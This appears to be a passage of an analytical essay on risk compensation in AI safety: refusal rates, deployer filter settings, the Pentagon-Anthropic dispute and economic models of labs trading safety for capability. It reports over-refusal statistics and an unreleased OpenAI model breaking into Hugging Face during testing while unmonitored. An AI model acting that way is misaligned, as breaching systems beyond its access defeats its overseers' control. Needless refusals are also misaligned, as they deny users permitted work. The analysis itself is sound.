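OpenAI missed its December date for allowing erotica in ChatGPT and delayed the feature again in March 2026, saying it had higher priorities. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that the old restrictions remained. OpenAI therefore hasn't traded away this part of its caution, even though its chief executive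 had announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica.

OpenAI made ChatGPT's tone friendlier with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. This doesn't necessarily make it less safe, because a friendly chatbot can still disagree. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, how right people thought they were depended on whether the response took their side, not on whether it sounded like a close friend or a machine.

### Were the refusals protecting anyone?

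Defenders of looser chatbots reply that many refusals were mistakes, so removing them does not reduce safety. They are right about many individual refusals. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports a study in which AI models chose between a sure option and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. It is hard to see what harm the extra refusals could have prevented.

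Newer models seem to make fewer obvious mistakes of this kind. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested answered nearly all the prompts in older sets of harmless prompts. On a harder set, though, Claude Opus 5 left 23.6% of prompts unanswered. The model refused only 6.2%, while a separate filter blocked the other 17.4%, which training the model to refuse less would not change.

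Evidence on requests that models usually refuse is more mixed. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) gives results from a test with 166 prompts in 32 categories, where a higher score mostly means fewer refusals. GPT-4o scored 17.7, GPT-5 scored 11.3, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 51.3. GPT-5 therefore appears to have refused more often than GPT-4o, the OpenAI model it replaced, despite the pressure from users. But the score doesn't measure how many of the refused requests were dangerous.

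To show that a developer has removed only mistaken refusals, we need to know how often the old and new versions of the same model refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones. Imagine 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The old version refuses 300 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones, and the new version refuses 100 harmless ones and 80 harmful ones. Of the 210 refusals that disappeared, 200 were mistakes, but the number of harmful requests answered doubled from 10 to 20. Measured against a model that never refuses, f is about −0.11, so most of the protection remains. But if the 10 extra answers help someone build a weapon, the harm could outweigh the benefit of correcting 200 mistakes.

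User ratings can't reliably guide a developer toward removing only mistaken refusals, because people also mark down justified ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a more targeted method. On prompts already identified as harmless, it rewards the model both for giving a helpful answer and for not refusing. How well this preserves safety depends on how accurately the prompts are sorted.

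Developers can also use AI models instead of people to rate answers. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than users did. Training on the AI judges' ratings would reduce the pressure to answer harmful requests, but it could also preserve mistaken refusals.

### Pressure for more caution

Developers also face pressure for more caution. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The next month, the company introduced parental controls. A year later it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and explicit content. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reports that the teen version also bars the chatbot from suggesting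 that it has feelings for the user.

Elgan argues that the teen version proves OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to for adults. The argument is fair for protections that would benefit anyone, such as a ban on the chatbot pretending to have feelings. It is less convincing for explicit content, which an adult may reasonably want and a 13-year-old shouldn't get.

ChatGPT for Teens may not provide much of the promised protection. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the child-safety group Common Sense Media gave it that rating in October 2026 after finding failures in five areas. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that some of the guardrails didn't work as OpenAI had advertised. If so, the engineering effect is small, and the benefit would fall short even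 if teenagers didn't change their behavior.

Regulators and public anger had a faster effect on xAI. Around the start of 2026, people used its chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photos of women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images and posted them on X. User ratings are no check on this kind of harm, because they come from the customer who asked for the image, who may be delighted with it, rather than from the person in the photo.

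In January, xAI first limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, who could still make images of real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. Within about a week of the first restriction, X said it had stopped Grok's account on the platform from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal, so the strength of that safeguard depended on where the user lived.

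## Safety settings and use limits chosen by deployers

A business that builds a product on a model can change some of the model's safeguards itself, while chatbot users have to persuade a developer to change the model's behavior. A bank's help desk and a video game may run on the same model with different filters. The deployer's choice applies to everyone who uses its product, whereas users of coding agents make similar choices for themselves.

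### Who can change what

A model can reach a deployer with three layers of protection. The first is behavior it learned in training, such as refusing to help someone build a weapon, and the deployer's settings don't switch this off. The second is software that checks requests and answers and can block them. The developer lets deployers adjust some of these filters but not others. The third is a contract in which the deployer agrees not to use the model for certain purposes. The contract can't block misuse itself, so it protects people only if the deployer complies or the developer can detect a breach.

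*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these layers for Anthropic's model Claude. The commercial version has all three. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic also can't directly see how the military uses Claude Gov. Its limits on military use exist only in the contract, and it has no technical means of enforcing them.

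### Default content filters

The Gemini API lets software send requests to Google's Gemini models. Deployers can't turn off its protections against severe harms. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among these harms. Deployers can adjust four other filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. For example, Google says a developer writing video game dialogue may want to allow more content rated as dangerous.

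Google has changed the default settings for its safety filters. According to its *Safety settings* guide for PaLM, an earlier family of models, the filters by default blocked anything with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Google at first kept the same default for Gemini. According to Google's newer *Safety settings* guide, the adjustable filters are off by default "due to the model's inherent safety".

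Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and has kept tighter control. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*, the default filter for GPT models blocks hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm of medium or high severity in requests and answers. The default for the image generator DALL-E also blocks low-severity content.

In 2024, any Azure customer could raise or lower these thresholds, but turning a filter off required Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" could apply, and customers could not become one at the time, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. An answer on the Microsoft Learn support forum also says that disabling the default filter requires special approval. Microsoft may once have required approval even to set a filter to block only high-severity content, according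 to support advice quoted in an undated forum thread, *OpenAI’s content management policy triggered wrongly*.

| | Google's Gemini API | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable filters by default | Off (earlier, blocked medium and high probability) | Block medium and high severity |
| Loosest setting open to any customer | Off | Block only high severity |
| Turning filters off | The deployer chooses it in the settings | Approved customers only |
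| Outside the deployer's control | Protections against severe harms such as child exploitation | The default filter can't be switched off without approval |

"Medium" refers to how likely content is to be harmful in the Gemini API's thresholds, but to how severe the content is in Azure's. A filter based only on probability may block a mild insult that it rates as very likely to be harmful, yet allow a vicious threat that it rates as less likely to be. Google Cloud, through which businesses can also use Gemini, uses both probability and severity by default, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*.

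Google's new default looks like risk compensation in the strict sense, because Google cites the model's improved safety as its reason for switching off another safeguard. Suppose an older model would give 100 harmful answers per million requests, and the filter blocks 70 of them, leaving 30. A safer model would give only 20. Six of those would get through with the filter on, 80% fewer than before, but all 20 get through with it off, only a third fewer. In this example f is about −0.58. Users are still safer than before, and the deployer no longer loses harmless answers that the filter blocked by mistake. The new default would offset much less of the safety gain if most deployers had already switched the filter off.

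Google's and Microsoft's guides describe the settings deployers may choose, but not how many deployers loosen or tighten the filters. The companies could publish the share of requests they handle at each threshold. The most useful figures from Google would cover the periods just before and just after the default changed, and would show how many deployers turned the filters back on. Deployers that switch a filter off may find it harder to judge the effect on their own products. On Google Cloud, switching a filter off also stops the service from returning safety ratings, so the deployer loses an easy way to count the risky answers it lets through.

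Microsoft promises to defend customers against copyright claims under its Customer Copyright Commitment, but in certain situations they must leave some filters on to remain covered. This gives deployers a reason to keep those filters on, since switching one off to avoid mistaken blocks exposes them to legal risk. When a deployer loosens a hate-speech filter, however, most of the harm may fall on other people.

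### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The best-known dispute over a deployer's freedom is about contract terms. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the military was already looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

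In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for it, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A promise to obey the law doesn't address either concern very well, because Claude could still make mistakes while carrying out a lawful order, and Amodei's concern about surveillance was partly that the law has gaps.

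The department's main argument was that the government, and not a supplier, should decide how the military operates within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also raised a practical concern, telling the court that Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. Commanders have good reason not to want to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation, but this is a stronger argument for settling exceptions in advance than for having no limits.

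On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the military to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk in early March.

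Rival suppliers made it easier for the department to refuse a compromise. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. Under his January order, new contracts with those vendors should also contain the "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed to his staff as "safety theater". Whether he was right depends on what the layer blocks and who controls it. A technical barrier against the two disputed uses could protect people better than a contract term that Anthropic cannot enforce, but it would add little if the department could remove it at will.

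### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the second law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that these decisions left Anthropic shut out of Defense Department contracts but free to work with other agencies. Defense contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

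On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic can't alter Claude or shut it down once the military has deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin said the department could still choose another supplier.

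The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, under a 2018 supply chain security law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that using Claude posed a national security risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favored more regulation of AI.

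The two courts emphasized different layers of protection. A restriction built into the model can stop a task halfway, which is a problem for a military user, but a contract term can't, and Lin treated the disputed limits as purely contractual. She also discussed Claude's refusal of some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. If the department is worried about unexpected refusals, deleting two sentences from a contract won't prevent them. Testing the model before deployment, which the department already does, is a better way to find them.

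On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Lin ruled against the wider measures, including the ban across all federal agencies.

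### Was the dispute about risk compensation?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude was mostly not a case of risk compensation, which would mean that the department wanted to use Claude more dangerously because Claude had become safer. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but he argued that Anthropic had no right to set the limits, and that argument would apply equally to a model that hadn't improved. It would have been risk compensation, and perhaps a reasonable trade, if Anthropic had permitted autonomous weapons after tests showed that a new version of Claude could reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

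The dispute is closer to user pressure from one very powerful customer. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use under that pressure before the break, then accepted a large potential loss to keep the last two. It presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that the measures would cut its revenue from defense-related clients by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

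Keeping the limits may not have prevented much harm overall. If the department gives the same work to a rival without such limits, f is −1 for harm from military AI as a whole, even though Claude is no more dangerous than before. The result could be worse than −1 if the replacement makes more mistakes, or better if the department can't find a model good enough for the job. Some chatbot users likewise take refused requests to another company's model. Other developers have seen what can happen to a company that refuses, and some may drop their own limits without being asked.

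### When a rule covers only the deployer

Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the developer's contract lets the deployer do anything the law allows. Governments could likewise regulate the businesses that apply AI but not the developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a theoretical model to show how regulating only those businesses could make products less safe.

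Their model has a generalist, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. They make their choices in order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist chooses how much performance and safety to build in.
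4. The specialist can add more of either but can't take any away.
5. They share the revenue, which rises with both performance and safety. If either company had walked away, both would get nothing.

The effect is easiest to see when we leave out performance. Suppose the generalist brings safety to level g and the specialist raises it to s. The generalist pays g² and the specialist pays (s − g)², so each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. The product earns s, which the companies split equally.

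With no rule, the specialist earns s/2 − (s − g)², and does best by adding 0.25 to the safety level g it receives. The generalist can predict this, so it expects to earn (g + 0.25)/2 − g², which is highest when g is 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.4, which is below the product's current level of 0.5. The generalist can now spend nothing on safety and rely on the specialist to meet the minimum. Reaching 0.4 alone costs the specialist 0.16 and brings it 0.2 in revenue, so it stays in business with a profit of 0.04. The generalist gets 0.2 at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before, so it stops investing and safety falls to 0.4. Without the rule, the generalist would have earned only 0.125 by not investing, because the specialist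 would have stopped at 0.25.

| Minimum safety level | Generalist builds in | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.3 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
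| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, a minimum for the specialist makes the product less safe only if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower minimum doesn't lead the generalist to stop investing, and a higher one makes the product safer, though at 0.6 the specialist only breaks even.

Rules for both companies can leave both better off, as in the last row. A promise wouldn't be enough, because once the generalist had built in 0.5, the specialist would make more money by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1. A rule prevents the specialist from stopping early, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

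Adding performance back doesn't remove the effect. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of the game with different minimum safety levels and revenue splits, and found cases where the minimum backfired under all three bargaining rules they tried. In a separate example with three specialists, a safety minimum that applied only to the specialists reduced safety in two of the three products. When they also varied how much it costs to improve safety and performance together, and regulated only the specialist, the generalist spent only on performance and left safety to the specialist.

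This resembles risk compensation in that the generalist takes less care because a rule makes someone else take more. But f can't describe the fall from 0.5 to 0.4, because the engineering effect is zero. If nobody had changed their behavior, a minimum of 0.4 would not have changed a product already at 0.5. With a minimum of 0.6, f is 0, because the product reaches the level the regulator expected even though the generalist has cut its own contribution by about 80%.

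### Which assumptions matter

A weak rule can backfire only if the generalist would invest in safety without it, which in this model requires that safer products earn more. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company would invest without a rule, so a weak rule could not reduce their investment. A larger share of the revenue makes the generalist more willing to leave the safety work to the specialist. If the generalist received only 20%, the range of minimums that backfire would shrink to between 0.45 and 0.5.

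The specialist must also be able to replace the safety that the generalist leaves out. This is plausible for a content filter, which a deployer can add or tighten, but much less plausible for a dangerous flaw that only the developer could find or fix in training. If the specialist couldn't afford to meet the required minimum, it would abandon the deal, and the generalist would have to keep investing in safety to earn anything. The generalist also has to trust that the regulator will enforce the rule. A real developer sells to many businesses, so cutting safety to exploit a rule in medicine could lose it customers in industries without such a rule.

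The theoretical model's most doubtful assumption is that the specialist, here the deployer, can only add safety. Gemini's deployers can switch filters off, and Azure's can raise the threshold for blocking content. If loosening a safeguard saves a deployer money or wins it customers, a rule against loosening it could bring a benefit that the model leaves out. The result is therefore a better argument for regulating developers as well as deployers than for leaving deployers alone. The result is also purely theoretical. Testing it would require a rule that applied only to deployers, and data on how much safety work developers did before and after the rule took effect.

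## Safeguards that let AI labs release more capable models

A developer can respond to added safety by building a more capable, and therefore more dangerous, system. Altman's argument for relaxing ChatGPT's restrictions was a mild example. The larger worry is that better safeguards will make AI labs comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have held back, which would put everyone at risk, including people who never use AI.

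### A lab's choice of capability

The essay that raised this possibility about reinforcement learning from human feedback explores it with a small economic model. People outside a lab do some amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which combines how capable its AI system is and how widely people use it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or turns out to be safe. The lab values a catastrophe at zero and survival at C + k, where k is the value of going without the system. The chance of survival is exp(−C/S), so survival is certain if the lab releases nothing, and each increase in capability does less damage when S is large. The lab therefore maximizes

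exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Adding a little capability raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the first at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab adds capability as long as the gain is larger, and stops when C + k = S. It therefore chooses C = S − k if S is greater than k. Otherwise it chooses C = 0, because even the first small increase in capability would lower the first factor proportionally more than it raised the second.

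When k = 1, the lab releases nothing at S = 1, and survival is 100%. At S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and survival drops to 61%. At S = 4, it chooses C = 3 and survival drops to 47%. These choices are still sensible by the lab's own standards, because its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.9.

This is worse than a full offset. If the lab had kept C at 1 when S rose from 2 to 4, the risk of catastrophe would have fallen from 39% to 22%. Instead it rises to 53%, so f is about −1.8.

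The result depends on k. If the lab thinks a world without AI is no better than a catastrophe, k is 0, and survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. This is the full offset Wilde predicted, even though the lab has no target level of risk. If k is negative, safety work helps. If k is positive, safety work backfires, because a lab that is content without AI holds back while AI is dangerous and goes ahead once safety work makes it safer. The essay gives the example of aviation: if airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so fewer would crash.

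### Why a limit on capability changes the result

So far the lab can always gain by making C larger. Suppose instead that C can't go above 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability without a cap | Survival without a cap | Capability with a cap of 3 | Survival with a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
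| 20 | 19 | 39% | 3 | 86% |

Safety work lowers the risk of adding capability, much as safer cars lowered the risk of driving fast for Peltzman's drivers. Up to S = 4, the lab uses that reduction in risk to add more capability. After that it has no more capability to add, so the full benefit of further safety work goes to raising the chance of survival.

A cap can come from technology, cost or law. Flying an airliner recklessly would save its passengers a few minutes at most, so once planes were safe enough to use, further improvements greatly lowered the risk per flight. In NASCAR, the US stock-car racing series, driving slightly faster can win the race, and the evidence for compensation there is especially strong, according to the essay. Compensation in AI depends on how far labs are below the capability they would choose if safety were no concern.

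Labs can also misjudge S. A lab that thinks S is twice its true value will choose C = 2S − k. With S = 4, that means C = 7 and survival of 17% instead of 47%. OpenAI made this kind of mistake in 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated its capabilities.

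The percentages are only illustrative, and the essay doesn't estimate how strong the effect is for AI. It uses an exponential formula for convenience, but the same result holds for other formulas in which survival depends on the ratio of C to S. A more serious simplification is the assumption that the lab responds immediately. In practice, a more capable model may take a year to build, and the world is safer in the meantime.

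### The climbing argument

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its thought experiment, you are watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up, she asks you for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. If you refuse, she may break a few bones, but if you help, she may fall from higher up and die.

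For AI, the argument has four premises.

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
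4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is implausible. They ask which premise we should give up.

The argument doesn't require risk compensation. AI keeps getting more powerful even if no lab becomes bolder, so a safeguard that only delays the first failure makes that failure worse. But Cappelen and colleagues also mention that safeguards could speed labs up, because AI that seems safe will attract more funding, and dangerous systems will then arrive sooner.

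Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. First, safety depends on "bottlenecks", such as the people who write the rules and the code, which can only become so reliable. Second, near-perfect safety requires precision, while random uses of great power can do enormous damage. Third, even if AI's ability to protect us keeps up on average with its ability to harm us, it will sometimes fall behind, and the later this happens, the more damage it will do.

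These are good reasons to expect failures, but premise 1 holds only if failure is nearly certain. If a safeguard doubles the damage of the first failure but has a more than one in two chance of preventing any failure from ever happening, it reduces expected damage.

Another reply challenges the second premise by proposing to limit the damage when failures happen. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation faces the same bottlenecks, and that undoing damage is harder than causing it. Mitigation that also delays failures, or makes their timing more variable, could do harm because late failures are so much worse than early ones. But they concede that some safeguards might be a great idea, comparing them to handles fixed to a cliff, which a climber can use to climb and can also grab as she falls. Sandboxes for coding agents are a little like this because they allow the agents more freedom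 but limit the damage.

The third group of replies concerns what happens after the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but you obviously should save it. They accept this, but point out that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters will happen regardless. In the example, losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself.

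The argument doesn't depend on extreme numbers. If losing the village raised the town's chance of survival by more than about 7 percentage points, expected deaths would fall. Early failures do sometimes make companies more careful. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, put its largest training run on hold and made closer monitoring mandatory for its most capable models. But OpenAI learned from this incident without anyone dying. A safeguard that prevents deaths while leaving near misses visible would preserve most of the lesson, so the argument works best against safeguards that hide problems until they become severe.

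### What competition adds

A lab with rivals has another reason to trade safety for capability. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each competitor divides its spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how competitive it is. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the paper's authors, calls the performance a company gives up a safety tax. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces and uses roughly 20% more computing power, according to Constantin. A rival that skips it can do a fifth more training on the same chips.

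A breakthrough that makes safety cheaper lowers this tax, but a lab can spend the savings on performance. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* examines what would happen if researchers found a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and told every company about it. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical research may not be enough to make AI safe, and that people also need to think about how labs use that research.

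*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that subsidizing safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably improve safety either, unless those developers care much more about safety than their rivals do. It also cites earlier research in which risk depended on what competitors knew about one another's capabilities and how far ahead the leader was.

Extending the lab-choice model to two labs shows why a lab may find it hard to hold back alone. Suppose each lab releases a system, and survival depends on the systems' combined capability. Each lab maximizes exp(−(C₁ + C₂)/S) × (its own C + k). The rival's choice multiplies this expression by a fixed number, so each lab still chooses C = S − k. With k = 1 and S = 4, both choose 3.

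| Choices when S = 4 and k = 1 | Survival | First lab's expected payoff | Second lab's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab releases anything | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both choose C = 1 | 61% | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| First chooses 0, second chooses 3 | 47% | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| Both choose C = 3 | 22% | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Both labs end up worse off than if neither had released anything. But if the first lab holds back alone, its payoff drops from 0.89 to 0.47, because it still faces its rival's risk and gets none of the benefit. An agreement to choose C = 1 would help both, though each would be tempted to break it. More safety work can make survival less likely. At S = 2, the competing labs would each choose C = 1 and the chance of survival would be 37%. Doubling S to 4 lowers that chance by 15 percentage points.

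In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research.

Competition can also push labs to be safer, which Amodei (2026) calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that its lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a capability race as well as the race to the top, which is a bad trade if the standard at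 the "top" is still far too low. In the lab-choice model, the race to the top raises S for everyone, and the capability race determines how much of that gain labs use to release more capable models.

### Releases that depend on safeguards

The clearest evidence that safeguards lead to bolder releases is that labs' own rules make release depend on them. A safety framework is a company's set of rules for what protections a model needs before the company may train or release it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra after finding that it might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the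 first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company prepared stronger safeguards for its release.

If OpenAI would have kept to its rule, the safeguards made Astra's release possible. This is deliberate risk compensation, and it can be reasonable, since Astra may be very useful to people who defend computer systems. OpenAI also held Astra back for a while because of its risks, which partly answers the objection that labs have no restraint to give up.

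Anthropic's November 2026 release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 distinguishes the effect of safeguards from that of the model more clearly, because both use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

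Suppose that, without these safeguards, Anthropic would have offered the model only to approved organizations. A general release might give 100 times as many would-be attackers access to it. Fable's safeguards would then have to stop 99% of their attempts to keep misuse at the level of a restricted release without safeguards. If they stopped 95%, total misuse would be five times as high, even though each attempt would be 20 times less likely to succeed. The added harm would be smaller if many of these attackers could already use another company's model.

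The Chinese lab Moonshot instead left cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot gave up some capability for safety, which is the reverse of risk compensation. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so the new one still made more than four-fifths of the gain it would have made with that material included.

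Moonshot also made the model's weights public, so anyone can run and modify it. Removing the material is probably harder to undo than a filter, which a user can delete, although someone could train the model on cyberattacks again. Whether Moonshot compensated depends on why it published the weights. If it would have published them anyway, the safeguard reduced the danger, but if it was willing to publish them only because of the lower score, the safeguard may have given more people a capable hacking tool.

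### Rules that loosen when rivals loosen theirs

Some safety frameworks let a lab relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The argument, as with chatbot refusals, is that attackers may get the same help elsewhere. For example, if a lab's safeguards would block 90 attacks a year, but 80 of those would succeed with a rival's model instead, the safeguards prevent only 10.

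But those 10 attacks are still worth preventing, and the argument fails if the rival's model is much weaker or harder to get. Such clauses also make each lab's caution depend on the least careful company. If five labs each have a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards in a given year, there is a 41% chance that at least one will, and that one release could loosen the rules at the other four. A safer clause would require the lab to show that relaxing its rules won't increase total harm, and to restore them if the rival improves.

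Constantin reports that OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since August because the old version, mostly from 2023, no longer fits its newest systems. The mandatory monitoring OpenAI announced at the same time was a move toward stricter safeguards, despite the cost and the competition.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic went further in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei noted that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*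 (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees toward projects such as alignment. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

The six-week delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a median of 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so much of the progress isn't lost. The estimate also doesn't measure how much the extra time improves security and alignment. The delay could be worth far more than three days if it prevents someone from stealing the model's weights.

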